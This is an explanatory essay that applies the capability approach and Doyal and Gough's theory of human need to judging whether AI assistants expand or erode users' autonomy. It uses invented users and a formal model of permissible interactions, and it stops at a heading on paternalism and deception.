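# The capability approach as a measure of whether AI assistants expand or erode users' autonomy and capacities

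## What the capability approach counts

The capability approach is a framework in economics and philosophy for judging how well people's lives are going by what they are actually able to do and be, such as whether they can read, get about, stay healthy, hold a job and keep friends. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced it in a lecture, *Equality of What?* (1979), as an alternative to judging by goods or by happiness. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of justice on it, with a list of ten capabilities. Len Doyal and Ian Gough's related theory of human need adds personal autonomy, the ability to make informed choices about what to do. Together, these theories can be used to ask whether people who consult conversational AI assistants such as ChatGPT, or hand tasks to them, end up able to do and decide more or less.

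Two imaginary users, Tomas and Joan, each open the same assistant about forty times a month and give it five stars, so they would look the same in a usage log and a satisfaction survey. Tomas moved country two years ago and began by pasting in every official letter he could not follow. He gradually learned what such letters usually require, and through one of them he found a retraining course, applied and got a place. He now answers most of his post himself and keeps the assistant for his coursework. Joan had always done her own paperwork and her mother's, but now she pastes in each letter and sends whatever the assistant drafts. The drafts are good, but she has lost track of which deadlines matter, and the accountant she used to ring with awkward questions has given her place to another client. Tomas has more options than before and Joan has fewer, though nothing has gone wrong for her so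 far.

### Resources, functionings and capabilities

In *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, Sen (1983) used a bicycle to trace the steps from owning a thing to enjoying it. A bicycle is a commodity, and one of its characteristics is transportation. Transportation gives the owner an ability to move about that he might otherwise lack, and moving about may please him. Sen judged the standard of living by the ability, rather than by ownership or pleasure. A person can own a bicycle without being able to ride it, and his pleasure depends as much on his temperament as on the riding.

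A resource is a means, such as a bicycle, an income or an account with an assistant. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as cycling to work or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning, which takes more than the formal freedom to do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) describes a citizen who has the legal right to vote but lacks the capability, because she lives 200 kilometres from the polling station and has no car.

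Conversion factors are the conditions that determine whether a resource becomes a real opportunity. The Stanford Encyclopedia sorts them by source. For a bicycle, personal factors include the rider's physical condition and whether anyone taught him to ride as a child. Social factors include norms about whether women may cycle, and environmental factors include the state of the roads. The idea extends easily to assistants. Tomas and Joan have the same resource, but what it does for each of them depends on how well they read the language, whether the tax office acts on the letters they send, and who else they could ask.

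A person's capability set is all the combinations of functionings within her reach. Sen (1988) defined it formally in *The Concept of Development*. If *n* functionings matter, one way of living is a list (*b*₁, *b*₂, …, *b*ₙ) that records how far the person achieves each of them, and the capability set is the collection of all such lists from which she can choose one. The definition uses whole lists because options that are available separately may not be available together. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a poor single parent could take a job with a long commute or stay at home and look after the children properly, but not both.

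The number of options in a person's capability set is a poor measure of their freedom. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* points out, a tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly any freedom, while eliminating malaria in a district greatly increases freedom without adding an option anyone could list. On this view, an assistant that offers ten wordings of the same email is closer to the first case, adding options but little freedom.

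The capability approach counts the options a person has, including those she never takes up. Sen explains why by comparing fasting with starving. Both people go without food, but the one who fasts could eat. To record that difference, Sen suggested writing an achievement as *x*/*S*, meaning that the person does *x* when she could have done anything in the set *S*. For the person who fasts, *S* includes eating. Delegating a task to an assistant has a similar structure, although the comparison is not Sen's. A person who could write a letter of appeal, but delegates it to save an hour, has a larger *S* than a person who delegates because she could not write one. The assistant has added something to the second person's *S* if she never could write the letter, but her *S* has lost something if she used to be able to. These two cases can't be told apart from the log, because the request is the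 same.

Standard economics tends to miss losses like Joan's. In consumer theory, a person's budget set contains every bundle of goods she can afford. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, observed that economists normally value this set by its best item, so they would count the consumer as equally well off if every other item vanished. Joan can still paste the letter in, which was her favourite option, and has lost only the others. Sen granted that people can argue about whether such a loss harms a person's real interests, but he called it a non sequitur to conclude that her freedom is unchanged because she still makes the same choice.

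### The case against income, satisfaction and resources

Sen's fellow development economists used income more than any other measure. Sen compared countries' 1984 national income per head with their life expectancy. South Africa had $2,340 a head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while China had $310 and 69 years, and Sri Lanka $360 and 70. Part of the gap came from how income was distributed within each country. A deeper objection, which would remain even if income were shared perfectly, is that national income measures the means people have, and people differ in what they get out of the same means. For example, two people with different metabolisms can eat the same meals and end up differently nourished.

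Satisfaction also fails as a measure for another reason, which Sen illustrated in 1979 with a disabled man who gets less happiness from each unit of income than other people do. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total of happiness, would give him less than the others because the money produces more happiness elsewhere. A follower of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged advantage by "primary goods" such as liberties, income and the social bases of self-respect, would give him neither more nor less on account of his disability. Someone who wanted to equalise everyone's total happiness would give him more. But if he is cheerful by nature and as happy as anyone else, he loses that claim to help too, even though he still cannot get about. Sen reasoned that if he still has a claim, it must rest on what he is able to do, which none of the usual measures record.

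A five-star rating measures how a person feels about a thing, so it shares the weaknesses of other measures of happiness. One weakness is that people adapt their preferences to the options they have, so their satisfaction can hide a loss. Sen still counted feeling happy as a functioning, as the Internet Encyclopedia notes, and a user who dreads opening the assistant has a real complaint. But the rating should not be used as a measure of the user's other functionings and capabilities.

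Usage figures, like income, record contact with a resource. Sen accused Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating goods as the embodiment of advantage when advantage is a relation between goods and people. But he conceded that an index of goods would work quite well if people were all much alike. Similarly, a usage log would be a decent proxy for what people gain from an assistant if everyone gained roughly the same amount from forty sessions. Tomas and Joan are a reason to doubt that everyone does, and a rise or fall in either one's sessions would be hard to interpret. Tomas might use the assistant less because he has learned what he needed, or more because his course has opened up new work.

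Widespread use of AI assistants could also increase the resources that non-users need. Sen cites Adam Smith's example of the eighteenth-century Englishman who needed leather shoes to appear in public without shame because everyone else had them. The capability to appear without shame had stayed the same, but it required more goods. Likewise, buses may be poor where most families own cars, so a family without a car can be worse off in absolute terms than it would have been in a poorer country. If landlords and public offices came to expect the kind of letter an assistant writes, people without an assistant could become worse off in the same way. A comparison of users with non-users would then overstate the assistant's benefit, because part of the gap would come from the non-users' loss.

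Liberal critics object that Sen's capability approach builds in a view of the good life, whereas resources are neutral because each person can spend them on her own ends. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sen replies that equal resources are less neutral than they look, because two people with the same ends and the same resources may have very unequal chances of reaching those ends. This is a good answer to the claim of neutrality, but it does not settle which capabilities to measure. Critics also object that capabilities are hard to observe. A company already has logs and ratings, whereas someone would have to investigate to learn what a user could do but does not.

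### Well-being, agency and the freedom to achieve

A measure of assistants needs two more of Sen's distinctions. The first is between a person's well-being and her agency, which is her pursuit of any goals she has reason to adopt, even if they do her no good. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who gives up a promising career to campaign for global justice in dangerous places, which lowers her well-being but not her agency. Sen (1984), in *Well-Being, Agency and Freedom*, held that neither perspective can be reduced to the other. The second distinction is between achieving something and being free to achieve it. Sen combined the two distinctions in a grid, which Frontline's *Capabilities, freedom and human development* describes. The examples below apply it to assistants.

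| | Achievement | Freedom to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| **Well-being** | The user's back pain has eased | She could get treatment if she wanted it |
| **Agency** | The bypass she campaigned against is off | She could mount such a campaign |

An assistant may help in one cell and harm in another. If it talks the campaigner out of a tiring fight and she sleeps better, her well-being has improved. Whether her agency has suffered depends on how the assistant persuaded her and what she wanted to achieve.

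Freedom is harder to measure than achievement because it is harder to observe. Sometimes an achievement can serve as a proxy. Sen treated life expectancy as a sign of the freedom to live long, because nearly everyone who has that option takes it. Few of the things people do with an assistant are chosen by nearly everyone who can do them. For example, a man who writes no letters of complaint may be unable to write one, or may have nothing to complain about.

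### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

Sen left open which capabilities matter most. Nussbaum names them. Her version, as she describes it in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), adds ideas of human dignity and of a threshold, and it comes with a specific list. Shortened from the full text in the Internet Encyclopedia, the list runs:

1. Life: living to the end of a life of normal length.
2. Bodily health: good health, enough food, adequate shelter.
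3. Bodily integrity: moving about freely, safety from assault, choice in matters of reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: using the mind in a way that education has cultivated, with freedom of expression and religion.
5. Emotions: attachment to people and things, free of the blight of fear.
6. Practical reason: forming a conception of the good and reflecting critically on the plan of one's life.
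7. Affiliation: living with and for other people, and having the social bases of self-respect.
8. Other species: living in relation to animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laughter and recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: taking part in politics, and holding property and seeking work on equal terms with others.

Nussbaum gives practical reason and affiliation a special place because she thinks they organise and run through all the other capabilities. Her entry on work, for example, includes being able to work "as a human being", which she spells out as using practical reason and having relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. A well-paid job that allowed neither would fall short. Similarly, a man who eats well because an assistant plans every meal, but has no idea why he eats what he eats, is well nourished but uses little practical reason in how he eats.

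Nussbaum also distinguishes internal capabilities from combined ones. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) quotes her description of internal capabilities as "trained or developed traits and abilities". A combined capability is an internal capability together with the outside conditions needed to use it. A practised speaker living under strict censorship, for example, has the internal capability for political speech but not the combined one. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she said that by capabilities she meant "the combination of internal formation with external possibility".

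Nussbaum's distinction between internal abilities and outside conditions may be the most useful one in the approach for assessing assistants, because an assistant can affect either part. An observer who uses it has to record which part has changed. Tomas learned to read official letters, an internal gain that would survive the loss of his account. Joan can still get a letter answered, so her combined capability for that task looks intact, but its internal part has weakened and its outside part now depends on one product. Nussbaum was not writing about software, and nothing in her theory makes it wrong to rely on outside conditions, as everyone does with roads and courts.

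The threshold is the level of a capability below which a person counts as deprived. Nussbaum holds that governments owe everyone each of the ten capabilities up to that level, and that plenty of one does not make up for a shortage of another, because each matters in its own right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, her threshold is so demanding that every existing country falls short, and she has named Finland as one that might nearly reach it. She leaves the exact level to democratic debate, and Ratti and Graves remark that it is not clear what the threshold is. Even a rough threshold would change how a measure of assistants works. An average gain across a million users could hide a group that has dropped below the threshold in practical reason, and on Nussbaum's view that group would need attention however well the rest were doing. However, she says in *Creating Capabilities* that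 her theory refrains from any comprehensive assessment of the quality of life, so using the ten capabilities as headings for measurement puts her list to a use she did not design it for.

In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum argues against Sen that the approach can ground a conception of justice only if it specifies a definite set of capabilities as most important to protect. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, Sen answers that a list philosophers fix in advance shuts out the people concerned, who should draw up the list through public reasoning and be free to revise it.

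### The approach in technology

Although Sen's standard example was a machine, the bicycle, research on technology and capabilities developed slowly. Ratti and Graves credit much of the progress to the philosopher Ilse Oosterlaken, who returned to Sen's example. Owning a bicycle greatly expands what a person can do in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, but does very little in a desert. Ratti and Graves draw on her work to identify three ways technology affects capabilities. It can expand them directly, given the right conversion factors. It can reshape the institutions that people depend on, as telemedicine changes the relation between doctor and patient. It can also alter what people take a capability to be, as social media have shifted common ideas of friendship, and so of affiliation. A log of one person's sessions would contain almost no evidence of the last two.

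In development studies, the geographer Dorothea Kleine developed the Choice Framework for research on information technology, including public internet access in Chile. It distinguishes whether a choice exists, whether a person is aware of it, whether she uses it, and whether she achieves what she chose. AI entered the same tradition through development policy. In *Three Kinds of AI Ethics*, Ratti (2025) interprets a 2019 United Nations roadmap on AI in terms of capabilities, because the roadmap covers how AI systems fit existing development goals and includes human capabilities among the layers that poorer countries need to build.

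*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* turns the theory into an audit method, with medical AI as its example. Ratti and Graves ask which conversion factors designers should assume that users need in order to benefit, and how the design handles information about those factors. They apply this method to an algorithm that scored patients' health risks using past health care spending as a proxy for need. As a result, it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending tracks need only among people who can get care, so access to care was the conversion factor that the designers had taken for granted.

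The audit has four steps. The developers document how they built the tool. Software then flags the passages in which they dealt with conversion factors or made assumptions about them. Auditors trained in ethics or social science study those passages, then discuss design changes with the developers. In the paper's imagined case, a company uses AI to choose which patients with diabetes receive prepared meals. An auditor might notice that the plan assumes every patient has a freezer and a microwave.

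This method is harder to apply to an AI assistant. The meal programme has one purpose, so an auditor can name the capability at stake and work back from it to the need for a freezer. People ask an assistant about leases, rashes and quarrels with a sister, and no designer could list all the relevant conversion factors in advance. The audit also relies on the developer's documents and data. An auditor can use these to identify whose circumstances a design has left out, but would need evidence about Joan herself to find out whether she has lost anything.

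## Personal autonomy as informed choice

Nussbaum gives practical reason a special place among her ten capabilities, but she leaves democratic debate to decide how much of it is enough. The philosopher Len Doyal and the social policy scholar Ian Gough, who developed their theory of human need without knowing her early work, explain in more detail what the ability to choose consists of. In *A theory of human need* (1991), they argue that all human beings have objective needs for health and autonomy, and a right to the optimal satisfaction of both.

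### From serious harm to two basic needs

The word "need" can mean an urge, a requirement for some purpose, or a claim that other people ought to meet. Gasper (2007), in *Conceptualising Human Needs and Wellbeing*, found scholars switching between meanings within a single paragraph. Doyal and Gough use "need" for goals that everyone must achieve to avoid serious harm. A want comes from a person's own tastes and culture. Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, uses the example of a diabetic and insulin to show that people can need things they do not want or have never heard of. The diabetic's need depends on her body and on what insulin does, whereas a preference for Bowie over the Beatles depends only on a person's own beliefs and attitudes.

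By serious harm, the theory means a "fundamental disablement" that keeps people from pursuing their own idea of a good life, no matter what that idea is. This is different from anxiety or unhappiness, and a contented person may still have suffered serious harm. Doyal and Gough illustrate this with Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, in which drugs, sex and ignorance keep everyone happy. If needs were only preferences, they argue, we would find nothing wrong with that society.

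People depend on others to pursue their goals, even private ones, and they learn what they are capable of through dealing with others. Serious harm therefore also means an impaired ability to take part in their society. Taking part without serious arbitrary limits is "our most basic human interest" and the universal goal from which the needs follow.

Gough's *Lists and thresholds* draws on Kant to identify what anyone needs in order to take part, whatever her goals and wherever she lives. To act and be responsible for acting, a person must have a living body in working order and the mental competence to deliberate and choose. The first basic need is therefore physical health. Survival alone is not enough, since a person in a deep coma is alive but unable to do anything. The second basic need is autonomy, "the ability to make informed choices about what should be done" and about how to do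 it. An autonomous person can form aims, form beliefs about how to achieve them, and check those beliefs against the evidence.

That last ability matters a good deal with assistants. A man who asks an assistant for three savings plans and picks one has made a choice, but if he can't tell a year later whether the plan is working, the choice was less informed than it seemed.

Gough also argues from needs to rights. Every social group imposes duties on its members, and it makes no sense to give someone a duty she cannot perform. The group must therefore ensure that its members have what they need to carry out their duties. On this argument, a tax office that expects Joan to file on time must give her some way to find out what to file.

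### The parts of autonomy

Gough calls this basic level autonomy of agency and says it depends on mental health, cultural understanding and opportunities. Mental health here means practical rationality and responsibility. Severe depression damages it in much the same way everywhere, through symptoms such as hopelessness and indecisiveness, even though cultures explain the illness differently. Cultural understanding is what a person knows about herself, her society and what it expects of her. It includes language and many local skills, and it requires teachers who encourage further enquiry. Tomas gained this kind of understanding when he learned what official letters usually ask for. Opportunities are chances to do things that matter in any society, such as working, running a household, raising children and acting as a citizen. It is hard to say how few opportunities are too few, because even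 very oppressed people make choices.

Gough lists six signs that a person has at least minimal autonomy, and suggests looking for the disablement that results when any are missing. The table pairs each sign with an AI assistant user who lacks it. The users are invented for this report, because Doyal and Gough were not writing about software.

| Sign of minimal autonomy | A user who lacks it |
|---|---|
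| Has the intellectual capacity to form the aims and beliefs common in her society | Asks the assistant what to do with her redundancy money, and cannot name anything she might want it for, even with help |
| Has enough confidence to want to act and take part | Has stopped answering his neighbours because he no longer trusts his own wording |
| Sometimes does act, forming consistent aims and communicating them | Sends her landlord whatever the assistant drafts, asking to stay one week and to leave the next, and does not notice |
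| Sees her actions as her own | Sends an employee a letter of dismissal and sincerely believes that the assistant dismissed him |
| Understands the practical limits on what her actions can achieve | Expects a well-written appeal to succeed although he knows the deadline passed a month ago |
| Can take responsibility for what she does | Gives her child a dose the assistant suggested, and cannot grasp that checking it was up to her |

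A single lapse would prove little, because everyone sometimes blames a tool. The signs also set such a low bar that nearly all users would pass, including Joan, although her losing track of which deadlines matter might raise a doubt about practical limits. A study that relied on these signs would find people in serious trouble but miss most gradual losses. Mental health, understanding and opportunities are more useful for tracking change because they come in degrees. Gough reports that he and Doyal used these three components to measure autonomy.

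The theory also describes a higher level, critical autonomy, which is "the capacity to compare cultural rules", to reflect on those of one's own culture, to work with others to change them and, as a last resort, to move to another culture. If an office keeps asking Tomas to prove his address, autonomy of agency lets him get the papers in on time. Critical autonomy also lets him ask why the office demands this only of newcomers, compare its rule with those of the country he left, and join other residents in trying to change it. An assistant might help him do either, but it could not give him the political freedom he needs to campaign for a change.

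Gough defines critical autonomy as autonomy of agency plus political freedom. The definition includes freedom because people under oppression often think very critically and creatively, so how much they think would be a poor guide to what they lack. Reflecting on one's own desires belongs to the basic level, autonomy of agency, and people everywhere can do it. A user who wonders whether she really wants a promotion is therefore exercising autonomy of agency, not critical autonomy, however searching her conversation with the assistant is. Critical autonomy is harder to measure, if only because few people try to change a rule in any given month.

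### Needs and what satisfies them

Everyone needs food, but nobody needs rice in particular. Gough uses the term satisfiers, which he takes from the economist Manfred Max-Neef, for the objects, activities and relationships that meet needs. Satisfiers vary between cultures, but some of their useful properties do not. Rice and bread both supply calories, for example, and any decent dwelling keeps out the weather. The theory treats these universal properties as intermediate needs, and groups them under eleven headings:

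- **Mainly for physical health:** nutritious food and clean water; protective housing; a safe workplace; a safe physical environment; safe birth control and child-bearing; appropriate health care.
- **Mainly for autonomy:** a secure childhood; significant close relationships; physical security; economic security; appropriate education.

An item belongs on the list only if it contributes to health or autonomy in every culture. Sexual relationships fail that test because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. The evidence comes from the natural and social sciences, including anthropology, and Gough expects the list to change as knowledge grows.

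Meeting one intermediate need more fully does not make up for a shortage in another. "More education is of no help to someone who is starving," Gough writes. Economists who study preferences, by contrast, normally assume that enough of one good can always offset a small loss of another. The theory of need allows a few limited exceptions, such as the extra food that people need in a cold place, but these do not make education a substitute for food. Likewise, learning a great deal from an assistant would not cancel a user's loss of a close friendship, so an assessor would have to record both.

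Needs can also be fully met. Extra food or security improves health or autonomy less and less, until more brings no benefit. Economic modellers still use this idea, and *What is required for a post-growth model?* notes that saturation curves often describe it best. Some satisfiers, such as vitamins A and D, do harm in large quantities. Researchers could reasonably check whether the same is true of assistants, since the tenth hour of advice in a week may well help a person less than the first, or may displace something she needed more.

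In this scheme an assistant is a satisfier. It can serve a tenant's need for education by explaining a lease, but drafting a reply that the tenant never reads does nothing for that need. Gasper observes that one satisfier can serve several needs, that many different satisfiers can often meet the same need, and that some proposed satisfiers do not work. He uses a study of humanitarian relief to show the danger of confusing needs with satisfiers. People who need food could be helped with grain, money or jobs, but someone who says that they need food aid has chosen among these options too early. Similarly, someone who says that newcomers need an AI assistant has not asked whether a language class or a clearer form would serve them better.

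*Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) uses self-determination theory, which holds that people have psychological needs for relatedness, competence and autonomy, to examine how users turn to assistants when those needs go unmet. Gough regards this branch of psychology as powerful support for his own theory of need, but it defines autonomy differently, as experiencing one's actions as self-directed and in line with one's values. A woman who talks through a job offer with an assistant may come away sure that the decision is her own, even though she based it on a wrong pension figure. She would have autonomy in the psychologists' sense without having made an informed choice.

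An observer also cannot infer people's needs from what they are drawn to do. Gasper stresses that some drives serve no important goal, and that people feel no drive toward some goals that are important. Joan needs to keep track of deadlines but feels no urge to do so. A usage log would show that she is drawn to the finished draft, but it would not show this need.

Someone has to decide what users need, and whoever decides gains power. *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence* (2022) warns that people rarely recognise this power, whether it belongs to individuals, companies, governments or, in future, AI systems. In *Thinking about Human Need*, Doyal admits that self-proclaimed authorities have long used the language of need to justify dominating others. As a safeguard, Doyal and Gough's theory requires knowledge both from experts and from the people whose lives are in question. An AI company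 that defined its users' needs from its own data would therefore have at most one of these two kinds of knowledge. Gough says he and Doyal have yet to work out how to reconcile the two when they conflict.

### Dependence on people and tools

"Autonomy presupposes interdependence," Gough writes, because people acquire their abilities, and their idea of what those abilities are, from one another. He emphatically rejects the view that autonomy means doing everything alone, which would imply that any help, including an AI assistant's, reduces it. Other philosophers reached a similar position by a different route. *Autonomy, Gender, and Politics* recounts that relational theories of autonomy arose in response to the charge that the ideal is too individualistic and ignores the importance of relationships and community.

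Joan already depended on other people before she used an assistant, since she rang her accountant with awkward questions. Switching from one source of help to another does not in itself reduce autonomy, but Joan has lost some understanding of her own affairs and the opportunity to ask her accountant. A clerk with severe dyslexia who dictates all his reports to an assistant may depend on it more heavily than Joan does, but his autonomy has grown if he knows what his reports say and can now apply for jobs that used to be closed to him.

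Gough also discusses a criticism of "unacknowledged dependence", the habit of imagining oneself self-sufficient while relying on other people and on nature. He has climate change in mind, but the idea applies to software too. A user who knows that she relies on the assistant for her tax return can prepare for its failure by keeping her old notes or finding a second adviser, but she has no reason to do so if she believes she is still doing the return herself.

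Dependence on an assistant may also change people's relationships with each other. *Convivial Conversational Agents* (2025) argues that a conversational system that ignores a person's relationships risks harming families and communities, and that researchers will probably have to supplement questionnaires about individual needs with qualitative study of groups. A survey of Joan would not cover her mother, whose paperwork now goes through the same assistant.

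### How the theory compares with Nussbaum's

Gough compared the two lists and found considerable overlap. Nussbaum's affiliation resembles his goal of participation, and her practical reason and bodily integrity are close to his autonomy and health. Both theories also rule out trading one item for another. Nussbaum's list has no separate entries for a safe environment or appropriate health care, while Doyal and Gough's omits play, relations with other species and some aspects of affiliation. A father who uses an assistant to invent bedtime stories with his daughter therefore gains something on Nussbaum's list, but he gains on Doyal and Gough's only if the stories improve somebody's health, relationships or education.

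Gough defends his own list against Nussbaum's. Nussbaum acknowledges that people disagree about including other species in hers, and Gough finds it incredible that this item could rank with bodily integrity. He also objects that she mixes what individuals need with the political conditions for getting it, as when her entry on affiliation mentions freedom of assembly. He doubts that she has shown the cross-cultural consensus she claims for her list, which draws on academic discussion and on conversations with women's groups, notably in India. His theory starts from what any action requires and then turns to science, which gives its two basic needs a firmer foundation, but he too relies on an agreement between cultures that he expects but has not demonstrated.

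Gough concedes that his theory underplays the difference between functionings and capabilities, and that giving it more weight would weaken the charge of paternalism, since a theory that aims at capabilities leaves adults free not to use them. For example, a woman who could easily learn the tax rules but prefers to spend her evenings singing would do poorly on a test of tax knowledge, but well on a measure of whether she could find out the rules if she wanted to. This problem affects autonomy less than health, because the theory already defines autonomy as an ability. Gasper accordingly places the two basic needs at the level of people's skills and capacities, and participation at the level of functionings.

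Sen worried that talk of needs treats people as passive recipients. Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, replies that people need to do things as well as have them, and that others generally can't do those things for them. An AI assistant, for example, can write a man's letter to his estranged brother but cannot reconcile with the brother for him. Fardell concludes that some capabilities are themselves needs, because no life could be good without them. That would give an assessor a reason to put the ability to understand a contract ahead of the ability to produce a tenth version of an email.

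Fardell also discusses the development economist Sabina Alkire's objection to lists that include autonomy as one item among others. She thinks freedom should count within each item. The choice of method would affect the scoring of a user who makes careful decisions about his health but hands over every decision about money. His overall autonomy score might be average, while separate scores for health and money would show that the problem was with money. Doyal and Gough's definition allows either method, since people make informed choices about particular things.

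### Objections from Soper and Gasper

In a review of Doyal and Gough's *A Theory of Human Need* that shares the book's title, the philosopher Kate Soper (1993) describes a dilemma for any theory of universal needs. If the theory stays abstract, hardly anyone will disagree with it, but it will give little guidance. If it is specific enough to guide policy, it risks presenting one culture's idea of the good as everybody's. She credits Doyal and Gough with facing the dilemma squarely, because their intermediate needs come with empirical criteria. Anyone who applies the theory to AI assistants faces the same dilemma. Few people would object to "informed choice" as a goal, but more might object to "reads her own official letters" as a criterion, since in many families one relative reads the letters for everyone and nobody is worse off.

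Doyal replies to relativists who say that needs exist only within a culture. He argues that they usually want to defend pluralism, but to explain why it is better than dictatorship they must say that it helps people flourish, and that answer is circular without a universal account of need. This is a strong reply to someone who rejects all universal standards, but it does less to show that any particular indicator is free of cultural bias, which was the harder half of Soper's dilemma.

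Doyal and Gough set their threshold at an optimum rather than a bare minimum. At the lower of its two levels, people have the health and autonomy to choose how to take part in their own culture, and at the higher they can also question it. For a practical standard, they took the best results any country had achieved, which in the late 1980s meant Sweden's, with Costa Rica and Sri Lanka as models for middle-income and poor countries. Soper objected that the whole world could not sustain Sweden's level of energy use. Gough replied that nobody can have a duty to achieve the impossible, so the standard must fall if resources require it. Paul Wetherly argued that a standard that changes over history is relative after all. Gough answered that the theory is "relative in time but absolute in space" because, although knowledge improves, the best available at any moment applies to everyone. A similar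 standard for assistants would compare users with the best-informed group anywhere at the time, and it would rise as that group improved.

In *Needs and basic needs*, Des Gasper (1996) criticised the structure of the theory, accusing it of both "over-reach" and "parsimony". It over-reaches because Doyal and Gough derive needs from the avoidance of serious harm, then use them to support much larger claims about critical autonomy and the best possible health care. Those claims require a stronger defence, particularly when medicine can keep very old people alive at vast expense. The theory is too parsimonious because it omits things like sex and religion, which matter greatly to many people but which some can do without. Soper similarly called the list "somewhat puritanical". Gasper proposed separating a narrow account of needs, for setting minimum standards, from a broader one for describing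 a flourishing life.

Gough accepts that the criticism is "well taken" but says it applies even more strongly to Nussbaum. He also says that the distinction between autonomy of agency and critical autonomy gives his two levels a firmer basis than Gasper allows. He acknowledges that he asserts these points rather than arguing for them, and the distinction does not explain why a theory about avoiding harm should extend to the higher level. Anyone assessing assistants can follow Gasper's advice and report the two levels separately without settling the dispute. If users no longer understand the agreements they sign, that is evidence of serious harm on almost any view. Users who seldom question the customs of their own society fall short of a more demanding ideal, which some of them may have good reasons not to share.

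## A formal model of how an assistant changes a person's options

To say exactly what Tomas has gained and Joan has lost, an assessor needs a way to write down a person's options and compare one set with another. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) extends Sen's notation to describe how AI systems can help or wrong the people they affect. London and Heidari meant the model as a common vocabulary for ethicists and engineers, not as something to automate.

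### The parts of the model

An invented example makes the model easier to follow. Nadia has fallen behind with her rent and receives an eviction notice. The model describes her position with five symbols:

- *x*, her resources, which include information, such as knowing that the council runs a hardship fund.
- *c*, her personal conversion factors, such as being able to read English and write a formal letter.
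- *s*, the conversion factors that lie in her society, such as whether the housing tribunal accepts online forms, or whether landlords shun tenants who complain. London and Heidari added this term to Sen's notation.
- *f*, a pattern of use: what she does with her resources. She could spend an evening and a laptop on a letter to her landlord, or on a film.
- *b*, the functionings that result, so that *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*).

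If *X* is the set of all resource bundles she could get hold of and *F* the set of all patterns of use open to her, her freedom is the set of every *b* she could reach:

*Q* = { *b* : *b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*) for some *x* in *X* and some *f* in *F* }

*Q* is the capability set, expressed in terms of its causes. Its subset *Q\** contains only the ways of living that reach the threshold on every fundamental capability. London and Heidari use Nussbaum's list of ten capabilities as the fundamental ones, and they call *Q\** a person's real freedom.

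On her own, Nadia has two feasible responses to the notice: she can leave by the date it gives, or write to her landlord, who gives more time to tenants who ask. With an assistant, she can also apply to the hardship fund, or find the fault in the notice and contest it. She writes to the landlord, stays, and delegates every letter to the assistant for the next year. A second notice arrives just after she has lost her account with the assistant. She is now too out of practice to word the letter to her landlord, so her only feasible response is to leave.

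Each response in the table stands for the whole way of living it leads to. The scores show how well that way of living serves two things Nadia cares about, with higher scores being better. The example assumes that any response she makes will work, which real advice cannot guarantee.

| Response | Staying near her daughter's school | Peace with the landlord | Meets the threshold for shelter | Alone at the start | With the assistant | Alone a year later |
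|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Write to the landlord | 1 | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Apply to the fund | 2 | 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Contest the notice | 3 | 0 | Yes | No | Yes | No |

*Q* therefore has two members at the start, four with the assistant and one a year later. *Q\** has one fewer each time (one, three and none), because leaving would mean Nadia and her daughter sleeping on a friend's floor.

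### Permissible interactions and meaningful benefit

London and Heidari distinguish a person's considered values, *v*, from her passing preferences, *u*. Her considered values are the well-informed standards by which she judges how far a way of living fits her idea of a good life. Her passing preferences are any other preferences she might act on. Following *u* does no harm in trivial choices, such as which pencil to sign with, but in momentous ones they regard a departure from *v* as a breakdown of agency. Nadia's passing preference at midnight may be only to stop thinking about the notice, and she would gladly send whatever the assistant drafts.

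They give *v* several scores to avoid assuming that everything in a life trades off against everything else. As a result, some options can't be ranked against each other. Contesting the notice is better for the school and applying to the fund is better for peace, so neither ranks above the other and Nadia has to choose. Her *maximal life plans* are the options that no other option beats, where one option beats another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Without the assistant, her only maximal plan is to write to the landlord, but with it she has two, which are applying to the fund and contesting the notice.

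An interaction, in this model, is anything another person or an AI system does that changes *X*, *c* or *s*. London and Heidari set two conditions that it must meet to be morally permissible:

- **The minimum condition:** if *Q\** had any members before the interaction, it must still have at least one afterwards.
- **The life-plan condition:** for every maximal life plan the person had before, she must afterwards have an option that is at least as good by her considered values.

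Both conditions are necessary but not sufficient. The minimum condition is deliberately weak, since someone may give up many options in return for something better. The life-plan condition is much stricter. A system would violate it by opening up a brilliant career but closing off the quiet life that the person valued just as much.

Either of two further conditions is enough for an interaction to count as what London and Heidari call meaningful benefit, or assistance. The first is that it improves a person's real freedom, above all by lifting her over a threshold she could not reach before. The second is that it advances her life plans, by matching every maximal plan she had and improving on at least one. Nadia's assistant meets the second condition, because applying to the fund is as good as writing to the landlord on one score and better on the other. Anything that only serves passing preferences,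 such as a smart speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone, is a weak benefit. Nearly every product benefits somebody in this weak sense, so a company commits itself to very little by promising "benefit".

The formula for improving real freedom is too strict. It requires a new option that is better than something already in *Q\**, so it excludes any benefit to a person whose *Q\** was empty. Yet London and Heidari say that lifting people over a threshold is the most significant benefit, and an assistant would do this for Nadia at the end of her year. The formula for weak benefit is too loose, because it holds even when nothing has changed, provided that one of the person's existing options is better than another. An assessor should follow London and Heidari's prose instead, which is clearer and requires an improvement either to add to the set or to replace what it removes with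 something strictly better.

### Paternalism, deception and domination

London and Heidari also use the model to distinguish assistance from several wrongs, in which someone steers a person towards a way of living without proper regard for her considered values.

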